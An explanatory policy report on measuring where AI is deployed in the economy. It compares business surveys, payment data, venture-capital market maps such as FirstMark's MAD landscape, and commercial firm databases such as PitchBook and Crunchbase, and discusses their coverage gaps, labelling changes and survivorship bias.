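# How well policymakers can measure where AI is deployed across the economy

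## What a regulator needs to know about AI in use

Deployment is an organisation's use of an AI system for some purpose, as distinct from building or selling the model behind it. A bank that runs a customer chatbot has deployed AI, and so has a hospital that uses AI to read scans. Some governments have deployment-stage rules, which place legal duties on organisations that use AI. These rules may require an organisation to assess risks beforehand, keep a person in charge of decisions or report incidents. To write and enforce them, officials need to know which organisations use AI, for what purposes and on what scale.

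Even for a question as simple as how many US businesses use AI, current estimates differ widely. In the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the U.S. Census Bureau runs every two weeks among businesses with employees, 25.0% said they had used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to the tables in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that 56.8% of businesses on Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, paid for AI in October. In the consultancy McKinsey's latest survey, presented in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function.

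These figures can all be right because each measures something different. The Census Bureau counts businesses that report using AI within a two-week window. Ramp counts its business customers that paid for an AI product during the month. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, so its figure is not an estimate for US businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the three figures and notes that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

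Each percentage is an adoption rate, the share of firms or workers that say or show they use AI, by a stated definition and over a stated period. Even if we knew that the true rate for US firms was 40%, it would hardly help an official decide whether to require checks on AI in hiring, because the 40% might include thousands of firms that screen job applicants with AI, or very few.

### From developer to deployer

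An AI system usually passes through several organizations before it affects anyone. For example, an AI company trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it. A software vendor builds a recruitment product that sends the model each applicant's CV and the job description, then turns the reply into a score. A hospital group subscribes to the product to recruit nurses, and its recruiters see a ranked list of candidates.

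A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or an AI system. The AI company and the vendor are both developers here, because the vendor has built a system around somebody else's model. The hospital group is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It would still be the deployer if its own programmers had written the product.

The chain can be longer, for instance when the hospital group leaves its recruiting to a staffing agency that has its own software. It can also be shorter. In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A hospital group that built its own CV screener this way would be both developer and deployer, and would not appear on any vendor's customer list. A recruiter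 might also paste a dozen CVs into a free chatbot from a personal account. AI would then be in use at the hospital without a contract or invoice, and quite possibly without the management's knowledge.

The hospital group also probably uses AI for more than one task. Its marketing office may use a chatbot to draft leaflets, its managers may use software that predicts how many nurses each shift needs, and its radiologists may use a program that flags suspicious scans. A mistake in a leaflet does little harm, but a bad forecast can leave a ward short of staff for a night, and a missed tumour can kill a patient. If a business survey asks only whether the group uses AI, the truthful answer is yes, which doesn't distinguish the leaflets from the scans.

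The group's position is common. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 56% of respondents say their organisations use AI in three or more functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from a special AI supplement to the BTOS, treats adoption as having three layers: whether a firm uses AI at all, which business functions it uses AI in, and which tasks its workers use AI for.

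The same AI system can pose different risks depending on how it is used. A hospital can use the same chatbot to draft leaflets and to rank job applicants. A rule about the model alone therefore cannot separate the harmless use from the consequential one, and a rule about deployment has to start from what the system is used for.

### Five facts about each deployment

New York City regulates the use of automated hiring tools at the deployment stage through Local Law 144 of 2021, which it has enforced since July 2023. Under the law, an employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. For a tool that selects candidates,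 the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6.

An official who wanted to find out whether employers obey this law would need to know five things about each deployment.

1. Who uses the system. The duty falls on the employer or agency, the deployer. A complete list of the companies that sell screening software would still leave the official without the name of a single employer.
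2. Which system. An audit is of a particular tool, and an employer with two screening products needs an audit of each. Employers do not always know what they have. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, points out that specialised software may contain AI without its users being aware of it, so a recruiter can say in good faith that the firm uses none.
3. For what function. Screening applicants brings the law into play and drafting the job advert does not, though one chatbot may do both.
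4. On whom. The people whom a system affects are often outsiders to the firm that runs it: applicants here, patients or tenants or borrowers elsewhere. The city has to know whether any of the candidates live there, and the auditor cannot calculate an impact ratio without data on candidates' sex, race and ethnicity.
5. How much. This has two parts, the number of people who pass through the system and the weight that its output carries. The New York law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Of two employers with the same product, one may reject everybody who scores below 60 while the other's recruiters glance at the score and read every CV anyway, and the law may bind only the first.

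Which facts matter most depends on the rule. If hospitals must report failures of diagnostic software, the regulator most needs to know which system failed, because a fault found at one hospital probably exists at every other hospital running the same version. If a legislature wants to exempt small users, the exemption depends almost entirely on how much each firm uses AI. A count of firms is a poor guide to this because spending varies so widely. According to Kharazian, the median firm on Ramp that pays for AI spends about $16 per employee per month, while the top 1% spend a median of about $10,200.

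The facts are hard to gather because different parties hold them. In the hospital example, the AI company can measure exactly how much text passes through the vendor's account, but may be unable to tell one hospital's applicants from another's, or even to tell that they are applicants. The vendor knows which customers have switched the scoring on, but cannot see what recruiters then do with the scores. The hospital group knows its candidates and its own decisions, but may not know which model the product uses or when the vendor last replaced it. A regulator who questions only one party, however thoroughly, will therefore usually learn two or three of the five facts.

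### Terms for what the data leave out

No existing data source covers all five facts for the whole economy, so officials have to rely on data that others collected for other purposes. A few statistical terms help describe the problems this causes.

The unit of analysis is the thing being counted, such as a firm, a worker, a payment or a single AI system. If two of the ten households on a street own five cars each and the rest own none, only 20% of households have a car, but the street averages one car per household. Similarly, where a few firms hold many AI deployments, the share of firms using AI can be low even when the average number of deployments per firm is high.

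Adoption rates for firms can be weighted by firm or by employment. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each do not, the firm-weighted rate is 10% and the employment-weighted rate is 91%. The gap for US businesses is smaller but large enough to matter. For the same firms in the same months, Bonney and colleagues found a firm-weighted rate of 18% and an employment-weighted rate of 32%.

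A sampling frame is the list from which a survey draws its sample. A school that picks parents to survey from its email list cannot pick parents who gave no email address.

That parent falls into a coverage gap, a part of the economy (or here, of the school) that is missing from a source because of how its makers put it together. Coverage gaps also occur without sampling. A supermarket that studies its customers through their loyalty cards learns nothing about shoppers without one, however many cards it analyses. Similarly, a data set with tens of thousands of firms can have the same gap as one with a few hundred.

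Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from data that leaves out failed or closed cases. Someone who judges a city's restaurant trade by the places that have been open for thirty years will think restaurants are a safe business. In data on AI use, the missing cases are start-ups that closed and trial projects that firms quietly dropped. These may be the most instructive cases for a safety regulator, since a firm may have dropped a system because it did harm.

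Definitional drift is change over time in what a source counts as AI, or as use, which makes its figures no longer comparable. If a town starts counting electric scooters as bicycles, its cycling figures will jump even if nobody has taken up cycling. The problem is current in the main American source, the Census Bureau, which has changed the wording of its AI question twice in the past thirteen months (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

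### Where the evidence comes from

Investors and market analysts draw market maps, which are charts that sort selected companies in a market by category. Companies such as Crunchbase and PitchBook sell access to firm databases, which record companies' funding and other attributes.

Governments survey businesses about their use of AI, for example through the BTOS in the United States. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) reports survey results on, among other things, which business areas use AI and what share of staff use it.

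Other surveys question individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, in which people report their own use of generative AI at work. For *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), economists at several central banks and universities asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI at their firms.

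Payment companies hold records of what businesses buy and sell. Ramp's data come from buyers. For some customers, Ramp also imports usage and billing data directly from AI providers, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers measure and charge for use. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) covers sellers by tracking the payments that nearly 20,000 AI businesses receive through Stripe, a payment processor.

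Lastly, there are registers, which are lists of individual AI systems in use that public bodies publish because a law or official policy requires them to.

| Kind of source | What it counts | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Market map | Selected companies, by market category | Venture-capital investors and market analysts |
| Firm database | Companies, with their funding and attributes | Commercial data companies, such as Crunchbase and PitchBook |
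| Official business survey | Businesses that say they use AI | Statistical agencies and ministries, such as the U.S. Census Bureau and the British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Worker survey | Individuals who say they use AI at work | Academic researchers, as in the survey that Allen draws on |
| Executive or consultancy survey | People who answer for their organisations | Economists and consultancies, such as Yotzov and colleagues and Tinkoff and colleagues |
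| Payment records, buyers' side | Businesses that pay for AI, and how much | Card and bill-payment companies, such as Ramp |
| Payment records, sellers' side | Revenue of businesses that sell AI | Payment processors, such as Stripe in the index by Tedeschi |
| Usage logs | Tokens or requests that pass through an account | AI developers, and companies that manage AI bills for others |
| Company documents | A company's own statements about its AI use | The companies, in annual reports and similar papers |
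| Register | Individual AI systems in use | Public bodies, under a law or an official policy |

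## Venture-capital market maps

Matt Turck, a partner at the venture-capital firm FirstMark, has published one of the best-known market maps, the MAD (machine learning, AI and data) landscape, almost every year since 2012. It shows, on a single page, the logos of companies that sell these technologies, from databases to finished applications. The number of logos grew from 139 in the first edition to 2,011 in the March 2024 edition.

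Many other investors draw market maps too. Project Awesome's *Awesome AI Market Maps*, a running catalogue, lists maps from the venture firms Headline, Speedinvest and Andreessen Horowitz for March 2026 alone. The maps are easy to make and read, and they often include a category for a new kind of product while it is still young. They are a natural place for an official who has just heard of "AI agents" to find out who sells them.

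### How FirstMark draws its map

Turck (2023) gave the fullest account of the method. A team of four made that year's edition. Some of the candidate companies presumably come from the firm's ordinary investing work, since Turck says the firm would do the research anyway. Readers also suggest companies. In *Announcing the 2025 MAD Landscape (Coming Soon!)*, Turck (2025) asked them to email names to consider. In comments under the 2023 post, vendors asked to be included.

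The team then decides which companies to include. In earlier years it favoured companies that had reached their second or third large funding round or, where the figure was available, had substantial recurring revenue. It also added the big established firms. By 2023 there were too many companies for that, and Turck announced a "more editorial, opinionated approach" that included many start-ups only a year or two old. An outsider could not reproduce the list by applying this approach. The map also has no sampling frame, so the share of its logos in a given box does not estimate anything about the economy.

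Each company then goes into a box according to its core product or what it is best known for. Turck makes exceptions for the cloud giants and a few other large firms, whose products appear in several boxes. A start-up known for customer-service software that also sells a CV screener would normally appear only under customer service, so somebody looking for CV screeners would miss it. Finally, the team adds company details from CB Insights, a firm that sells data on start-ups, to the interactive version.

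Turck acknowledges that the map's makers lean towards start-ups because they are venture capitalists, and that, being American, they probably give too much room to American companies and too little to those in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

### Lists that rank by numbers

Some makers of market maps use measurements instead of judgement. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) publishes a list of the top 100 consumer AI products about every six months. The latest edition, *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore 2026), ranks 50 websites by monthly visits, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb, and 50 mobile apps by monthly active users, using data from Sensor Tower, another analytics firm. Anybody with the same data could reproduce most of the ranking. However, a16z still uses judgement to decide what counts as an AI product, and it has changed its answer several times.

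In March 2025, a16z's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* left out products that had merely added AI features, such as Canva and Notion, and removed older photo editors such as Picsart. A year later a16z included all three, arguing that AI companies could no longer be separated from other software companies. At Notion, for example, the share of paying customers who also paid for AI had risen from 20% to over 50% in a year. But because the inclusion rule changed, Notion's arrival on the list is weak evidence of when its users adopted AI.

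CB Insights compiles the AI 100, a list of 100 promising AI start-ups. In February 2026 it invited companies to apply, with a deadline eleven days later (CB Insights, 2026). For the 2025 list, its analysts considered 17,000 young private companies that had raised money within the past year and were looking for more, according to *Up-and-Coming Startups*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CB Insights' *AI 100* (2025) drew on the companies' deals, partnerships, investors and patents, and on a proprietary score of company health. The pool of 17,000 would have excluded companies that fund themselves from revenue and want no investors.

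A second *AI 100* appeared on 12 November 2026, from the venture firm Bessemer Venture Partners and the technology publication Newcomer. It replaces Bessemer's older list of cloud companies. It covers only private companies, and its makers call the selection "part art, part science". It lists the payment companies Ramp and Stripe as makers of AI applications.

### The makers' financial stake

FirstMark invests in the field it maps. Turck's investments include Dataiku and Synthesia, according to Project A's conference profile *Matt Turck*. Both names have an asterisk in the post that accompanied the 2024 map, apparently to mark the firm's own companies. Andreessen Horowitz notes on its lists that some information may come from companies it has invested in, and that it has not independently verified third-party information. CB Insights has a different interest, because its lists advertise the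 database it sells.

Investors have reasons to include their own companies and to make a field look large and busy, but much less reason to list a product that does not exist. A logo on a market map is therefore decent evidence that somebody is selling the product, but officials can infer very little from a company's absence.

### Two thousand logos, then 1,150

The risks of reading a map as a measurement become clear when we compare editions.

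| Edition | Logos | Some boxes added | Some boxes dropped | Makers' main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,416 | Generative AI applications, vector databases, crypto analytics | Security, metrics stores | Room for generative AI |
| 2024 | 2,011 | AI observability, AI safety and security, local AI | Crypto analytics, query engines | A wave of new AI start-ups |
| 2025 | About 1,150 | Agent platforms, agent infrastructure | Open-source section, agriculture, transportation | Legibility, and more space for the largest companies |

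The map grew by 595 logos between 2023 and 2024. *Full Steam Ahead* (Turck, 2024) reported 578 new entrants, which cannot be right, because the map could not have grown by more logos than were added. A blogger who extracted the data behind the interactive version found 1,993 entries, 577 more than in 2023 (*这是AI应用元年吗?*, 2024). The 578 is therefore probably the net growth from an earlier count, and the numbers of additions and removals are unknown. The blogger also found that many companies appeared in more than one category, so the map had fewer companies than logos.

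The next edition, published in October 2025 in Turck and Kabeer's *Bubble and Build* (2025), shrank to about 1,150 logos, roughly 860 fewer than the 2024 map. The description of a podcast episode, The Joe Reis Show's *The 2025 MAD Landscape w/ Matt Turck* (2025), gives the number removed as over 1,000. If both figures are right, about half of the 2024 logos were removed in nineteen months and at least 140 or so were added.

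Turck and Kabeer cut the number of companies on the 2025 map because there were too many to fit legibly on a page, and because they wanted to give more room to firms such as NVIDIA and OpenAI. A plot of the logo counts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 would show a boom followed by a collapse, even though they describe "an explosion of new companies and products". Some of the removed companies had surely failed, but the map does not distinguish them from companies removed for other reasons.

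Their announcement includes no count of companies that changed categories, but revising the categories moved whole groups at once. In 2024 the team split "Horizontal AI / AGI" into commercial and nonprofit research, which reclassified every laboratory in the old category without any change in its work.

### New uses, and vanished ones

The best argument for market maps is that they show new types of product early, and the editions partly support it. The four AI boxes that FirstMark added in 2024 (observability, developer platforms, safety and security, and local AI) all had counterparts in the edition a year and a half later. Officials could learn from the 2025 agent boxes that companies were selling software that carries out tasks, and which companies to call. A regulator drafting guidance on such products can learn a good deal from ten vendors' websites before anyone has measured adoption.

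Other boxes did not last. FirstMark added one for crypto analytics in 2023 and deleted it in the next edition. It also added a metrics-store box in 2021 that was gone by 2023, and a box for customer data platforms in 2023 that was gone by 2025. A new box is therefore worth investigating, and it is stronger evidence if it survives into a second edition.

Rankings based on usage data can also lag behind actual use. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps, took off in January 2026. The March edition of the a16z list used January's data and left it out, though Moore noted that February's data would have put it in the top 30 websites. In the same edition, Moore wrote that the rankings "increasingly undercount" the AI products people use most, since a programmer can spend eight hours a day with an AI tool and barely register in web traffic.

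In October 2026 a16z therefore added a third ranking, based on US consumers' card spending. 赵 reported in *a16z深度报告*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that 29 of the top 50 products by spending were on neither of the traffic lists.

In the same edition, Moore excluded products designed mainly for sexual content, adding that this did not mean demand had fallen. Under the old rule, these products would have taken more than 20% of the places on the web list, according to 赵. California already regulates a closely related use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarises the state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, as requiring operators to prevent the bots from producing sexually explicit material, among other duties concerning minors. A legislator who relied on the newest list would miss one of the products' most sensitive uses.

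### Buyers, in-house systems and old software

A market map helps with two of the five facts that an official needs about a deployment. It names some of the systems, and its boxes suggest what they are for. An official enforcing New York's hiring law could use the "Human Capital & Talent" box in the 2025 MAD landscape to find vendors to question, but not employers, because maps never show buyers. Maps also omit AI systems that a hospital builds for itself, because those systems have no vendor whose logo could appear.

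Established software is a larger omission. In 2023 FirstMark deleted its security box because nearly all of the thousands of security start-ups used AI by then. In its industry boxes it kept mostly "AI-first" companies, since many larger firms in finance, health and manufacturing had built some AI into their products. So the map covered these fields less thoroughly just as AI was spreading through them. If a hospital got scan-reading AI through an update to software it had owned for years, the supplier would probably not be on the map, even though a regulator of medical AI would care a great deal about it.

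Market maps also cover companies without outside investors poorly. PitchBook's *Q1 2023 Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Report* (2023) restricts its map to companies that have received venture capital or other notable private investment. That rule would exclude the image generator Midjourney, which Turck credits with $200 million in revenue and no investment. A commenter on the 2023 MAD landscape, apparently from the data-software firm Ab Initio, complained that the firm was missing from at least five boxes despite having 27 years in business and many of the largest international organisations as customers.

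Whole sectors can also disappear from the maps while businesses in them, such as farms and bus companies, continue to use AI. Turck and Kabeer's *The 2024 MAD (Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence & Data) Landscape* (2024) had a box each for agriculture and transportation. FirstMark's *The 2025 MAD (Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence & Data) Landscape* (2025) has only four industry boxes: health and life sciences, finance, robotics and industry, and aerospace, defence and government.

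Even a simple count from an investor's own records depends on the label. The start-up investor Y Combinator sorts the companies it has funded by subject. Its directory listed 1,414 under "AI" in April 2026 (Y Combinator, 2026) and 848 under "Artificial Intelligence" in May.

### An investor's estimate before Congress

Investors' numbers reach policymakers. In March 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published *Two Loops*, a paper by Ngor Luong on China's strategy of releasing AI models that anybody can download. The headline figure in AI Productivity's *80% of US AI Startups Now Use Chinese Open-Source Models, Congress Warned* comes from that paper.

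The 80% seems to come from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who in 2025 gave it as an estimate only for start-ups that pitched to the firm and built on open models. Many start-ups use closed models from companies such as OpenAI. If a quarter of them use open models, and 80% of that quarter choose Chinese ones, the share among all start-ups is 20%. Even that figure would cover only companies that pitch to one investor.

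Luong concludes that limiting China's access to computing power for training may not stop it from gaining an advantage by using AI in its factories. This argument depends on what happens in Chinese industry, so it does not need the 80% figure. The headline's inference that most American AI start-ups build on Chinese models fails without that figure. The figure is an even weaker guide to deployment, because the start-ups are mostly developers and it does not identify any hospital or bank that runs a Chinese model.

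## Commercial firm databases

Commercial firm databases cover far more companies than a market map or one investor's records. PitchBook sorts three million private and public companies by line of business, according to its *What are industry verticals?*. In *PitchBook vs Crunchbase*, Kaufman (2026) cites Crunchbase's figure of more than 4 million private companies. A record typically gives a company's name, location, line of business, managers, and the funding rounds in which it raised money from investors.

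Most paying customers are investors, bankers and sales teams looking for companies to fund, buy or sell to. They care about current information, so the providers put less effort into old records, as Ewens (2021) points out in *Comment on "Venture Capital and the Transformation of Private R&D for Agriculture"*. Governments still rely on the data. The British government, for example, uses several commercial sources to count the country's AI companies.

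### How a company gets a record

To build a company's profile, PitchBook's staff or software find a source that names the company, check that the company falls within PitchBook's "tracking scope", and then research it further. In 2024 PitchBook said this process can start with a news article, a client's request, a regulatory filing, or a find by one of its web crawlers (programs that read websites automatically). News is its largest source, according to its help pages. However, the outlets its researchers read include Business Wire and PR Newswire, which distribute companies' press releases, so part of this news is companies' own publicity.

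The main regulatory filing is Form D, a notice that US companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission when they raise money privately. PitchBook's researchers also call and email people involved in deals every quarter. Morningstar, which owns PitchBook, says in *How is AI impacting PitchBook data gathering and processing?* (2026) that AI takes in and classifies the material and people validate the results.

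Crunchbase began in 2007 as a technology blogger's list of the start-ups that the blog covered, and the list grew like a wiki, according to Ewens. The Kauffman Foundation's *The Future of Entrepreneurship Data* describes Crunchbase as a database that expands through contributions from users, investment firms and partners. Crunchbase now also uses news outlets and government filings, which its analysts review.

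CB Insights, which makes one of the AI 100 lists, has published an undated account of its methods, old enough to name Twitter as a source. At the time, software collected 70% of its data and investors submitted the other 30%, up from around 10% a year earlier. CB Insights attributed the rise partly to investors' "enlightened self interest", since they wanted its clients to see the companies they had backed. PitchBook similarly promises firms more visibility among dealmakers when it asks them to update their profiles.

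A vendor seeking investors or a buyer therefore has good reason to make sure it has an up-to-date record. A firm that has supported itself for fifteen years by selling shift-planning software to care homes has little reason to do so. It may never have issued a press release or filed a Form D, even though its software determines how many carers are on duty at night.

The databases can also miss young companies, because many start-ups first raise money through notes that later convert into shares at a price set in a future round. Hathaway explains in *Hidden First Rounds* that these early rounds do not appear in the data until the company raises a priced round, so a company that closes before then may never be recorded.

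### The AI tag

Britain has no official industry code for AI, and providers of firm databases have had to draw up their own categories. PitchBook assigns each company an industry and also groups companies into more than 50 "verticals", which are specialisms that cut across industries. Its AI and machine-learning vertical covers work on computers that perceive their surroundings and act towards goals, and on programs that learn from data. The published definition sets no minimum for how much of a company's business has to depend on AI.

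PitchBook has a second, stricter AI list. Its standard verticals rely on keywords, but for this list analysts hand-pick only companies whose primary business is in the vertical, according to PitchBook's *Understanding Analyst-Curated Verticals*. The page gives the example of Huel, which sells nutritional meals online. Huel carries the standard e-commerce tag but is not on the hand-picked e-commerce list because it is a food company. Similarly, an established maker of hospital records software that added a scan-reading feature might carry the standard AI tag but be missing from the hand-picked list. An investor looking for pure AI companies would prefer the hand-picked list, but a regulator of medical AI would probably need the longer standard list.

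Two officials using the same database could also report very different numbers of vendors, depending on how they search. Suppose an official in New York wants to find makers of automated hiring tools and enters two verticals, AI and HR technology. According to PitchBook's *How to search using industries, verticals, and keywords*, the database combines search terms with "or" by default, so the official would get every AI company and every HR technology company. Switching to "and" would give a much shorter list, but it would miss any screening company without the AI tag. Another option adds related keywords, which lengthens the list again.

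Ewens tested how well such labels work in agriculture by matching US farm-technology start-ups in PitchBook with those in VentureSource, a database then owned by Dow Jones. Searching VentureSource by its farming category gave 51 matches. Also searching company descriptions for words such as "farm" and "harvest" apparently raised this to 105, partly because VentureSource filed tractor-guidance software under software. PitchBook gave the start-up Aerial Intelligence no agriculture label, though its description strongly suggested one. AI is probably harder to label than farming because it can be a component of almost any product.

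### Checking the databases against real contracts

To audit a database, researchers need records from an independent source. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2002), in *How well do venture capital databases reflect actual investments?*, used the original contracts. Thirteen venture-capital partnerships gave them complete documents for 143 funding rounds at 98 companies, mostly from 1996 to 1998. The researchers looked for each round in Venture Economics and VentureOne, the two main databases of the time. They counted a round as found if the record had the same investor, listed an amount and was dated within four months of the contract.

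Venture Economics included 124 of the rounds, and VentureOne included 116. Each database had about 85% of the rounds after 1993. The gaps were larger in dollar terms. The investors had committed $1,142 million, and the databases showed roughly 70% and 80% of that, respectively.

Venture Economics was more likely to include large rounds and those raised by Californian companies. The estimated chance that it included a round was 98.4% for a Californian company and 89.5% for a company elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues found no significant bias in VentureOne, although 143 rounds are too few to rule out a modest one. Neither database was more likely to include companies that later went public, which is some evidence against the suspicion that these databases over-represent successful companies.

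Even when a database included a funding round, it could record the wrong amount. The typical amount was correct, but for ordinary rounds Venture Economics was within 5% of the true figure only 70% of the time, and VentureOne was 80% of the time. Venture Economics listed one round at more than 30 times its real size. Both databases were least accurate for rounds in which investors commit money in stages, sometimes recording the full commitment and sometimes only the first payment.

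Retterath and Braun, in *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases*, repeated the exercise with newer databases. They compared the entries in eight databases with verified private information on 339 funding rounds at 108 companies, mostly European. VentureSource, PitchBook and Crunchbase had the best coverage and were the most accurate. Larger rounds were again more likely to be present, and their entries were also more likely to include the amount raised and the company's valuation.

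This bias matters more to a safety regulator than to an investor. A vendor with a small first funding round can sell a tenant-screening tool to fifty landlords, and it needs far less money than a company that trains its own models.

There is little independent evidence on the current products. In October 2026, Kaufman found no published error rate for Crunchbase or PitchBook, and neither company had published how much of a sample chosen by someone else it covered. Crunchbase says it lists 264,112 early-stage companies and PitchBook 227,071, but does not explain how it counted either. Kaufman drew a random sample of 200 from the 834 US venture-capital funds that had filed a first Form D between July and September 2026, so that others could look them up in the two databases. Kaufman had no PitchBook subscription and did not run the test. A small directory on Kaufman's own website listed the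 firms behind only 25 of the 200 funds.

An agency could run a test better suited to its own purposes. A health regulator, for example, could take the names of 200 software suppliers from hospitals' purchasing records and look each one up in a commercial database. That would measure coverage of vendors that hospitals use, which none of these audits does. Kaplan and colleagues and Retterath and Braun started from companies that had already raised venture capital. Kaplan and Lerner (2016), in *Venture Capital Data*, put such companies at about one in 500 of the new US firms with employees each year, or fewer than 1,200 out of 600,000. Finding 85% of the rounds is a good result for that group, but it doesn't measure coverage of the other new firms.

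### Closed companies

The audits' findings on failure are less consistent. A 2011 study by Maats and co-authors, summarised by Kaplan and Lerner, used outside sources to trace what became of the companies backed by 40 venture-capital funds that started between 1993 and 2003. VentureXpert, the successor to the Venture Economics database, marked fewer than 10% of the investments as defunct, while the true share was over 20%. VentureSource, the successor to VentureOne, also understated failures, though by less.

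Maats and co-authors had the full list of investments for two of the funds, from an institution that had invested in both. VentureXpert included far more of those investments than VentureSource did, and the ones missing from VentureSource were mostly failures. (Kaplan and Lerner write that the missing cases were "funds", but they are describing the companies in two funds' portfolios.) Two funds are a small sample for a general claim. The result can be reconciled with the 2002 finding that neither database favoured companies that went public. Most companies that avoid failure never go public, so a database could easily omit failures without over-representing the few companies that do.

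A database understates the failure rate of start-ups if it is more likely to omit companies that closed than companies that survived. Suppose that investors back 1,000 AI start-ups and 400 of them close. If a database includes 90% of the 600 survivors (540) and 50% of the closures (200), the failure rate calculated from it is 200 / 740, or 27%, while the true rate is 40%.

The error grows if the database also mislabels some closures, as VentureXpert did. If half of the 200 closed companies still appear as active, the apparent rate falls to 100 / 740, or 14%.

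A closed vendor raises a further problem for regulators that it doesn't raise for investors, because its product may still be running. Software that the vendor hosts on its own servers usually stops working soon after the company closes. But a program installed on a hospital's own computers can keep flagging scans for years, with nobody left to correct its faults or explain to an auditor how it works. Another company may also buy the product and sell it under a new name.

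To continue the invented example, suppose that each of the 400 closed start-ups left two customers still using its software, making 800 deployments without a working supplier. The database has records for half of the closed start-ups, so an official who traced every recorded one could reach at most 400 of the deployments. An official who searched only for active companies, as is natural when looking for vendors, would reach none if every closure was correctly marked.

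Renamed companies cause a similar difficulty. Kaplan and Lerner found that VentureXpert and VentureSource indexed companies only under their latest name and recorded earlier names haphazardly. A hospital's six-year-old contract with a company that has since been renamed would carry the old name, which may be missing from the databases.

### When the label changes

The number of AI companies in a database can rise because people are founding more of them, but also because existing companies have started to describe themselves as AI companies, the provider has improved its coverage, or the definition of an AI company has changed.

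A change in a database's coverage can look like a real trend. Ewens used PitchBook data to plot the number of US farm-technology start-ups raising money each year, and the increase coincided with PitchBook's founding in 2007. Ewens asked whether this was a real boom or a change in coverage, and warned that merging several databases can create spurious trends because providers change their methods over time.

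Commercial databases tend to undercount deals in the most recent years because providers add many early-stage deals late. For this reason, Hathaway (2019), in *Lagged Deals and the Dynamic Nature of Venture Capital Databases*, avoided reporting a 2018 total in February 2019, although most of the major providers publish annual figures around that time. A chart may therefore show a dip in the latest year that disappears when the chart is redrawn two years later.

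Retrospective tagging also changes historical counts. PitchBook attaches its tags to companies, so if a company founded in 2012 adds a chatbot in 2025 and gains the AI tag, a search for AI companies founded in 2012 will presumably now include it. The recorded "AI sector" of 2012 would grow because of a product added in 2025.

The UK government's annual AI study, *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), shows several of these effects. It draws on commercial sources, including Bureau van Dijk for company accounts and Beauhurst for investment, and on web data from glass.ai, a company that reads business websites automatically. It counted 3,170 AI companies in 2022, 3,713 in 2023 and 5,862 in 2024, a rise of 58% in the final year.

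| Size of company | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (1–9 employees) | 2,150 | 4,114 |
| Small (10–49) | 1,047 | 896 |
| Medium (50–249) | 357 | 532 |
| Large (250 or more) | 159 | 320 |
| All | 3,713 | 5,862 |

The study reports that registrations of AI companies peaked in 2023 at about 650, so at most about 650 of the 2,149 additional companies can have been founded in 2024. The other 1,500 or so must have existed already. Some had presumably just begun to sell AI products, while others had been selling them for years without being in the data.

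The study used better web data than before, which would raise the count. It also applied stricter criteria, because references to AI had multiplied on business websites and in marketing, and this would lower the count. The published totals do not separate the two effects. The study attributes the entry of 165 large firms, including Fujitsu and the London Stock Exchange Group, to a combination of new AI services and more frequent mentions of AI in how the firms describe their products.

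The revenue figures are even more sensitive to such decisions. The study counts all the revenue of "dedicated" companies, which earn their money mainly from AI. For "diversified" companies, where AI is part of a broader business, it estimates from web data how many employees work on AI and counts a corresponding share of revenue. The sector's revenue rose by 68% in 2024, to £23.9 billion. Diversified companies accounted for 96% of the increase, while the revenue of dedicated companies rose by only 9%.

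The UK government considers the headline estimates comparable from year to year and cautions only about the finer breakdowns. The company counts seem less comparable than that suggests. An official who used the series to measure how fast AI was spreading through British business would overstate the speed by an unknown amount.

In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which commissioned the sector study, also worked with the data company The Data City on a separate classification. The Data City's *Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* covers companies engaged in the "development, deployment, and application" of AI, while the sector study leaves out companies that only adopt AI products made by others. The two sources could therefore differ on whether a given accountancy firm belongs to the AI sector, even if both apply their own definitions correctly.

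### Suppliers without their customers

That exclusion is deliberate, and it shows the main limitation of firm databases for regulating AI in use. They were built around companies that sell things and raise money. In the hiring example, a list of AI companies would include the AI company and the recruitment vendor but not the hospital group, which is the deployer. PitchBook may well have a profile of the hospital group that covers its owners and deals, but compiling that profile would not lead a researcher to ask what software the recruiters use.

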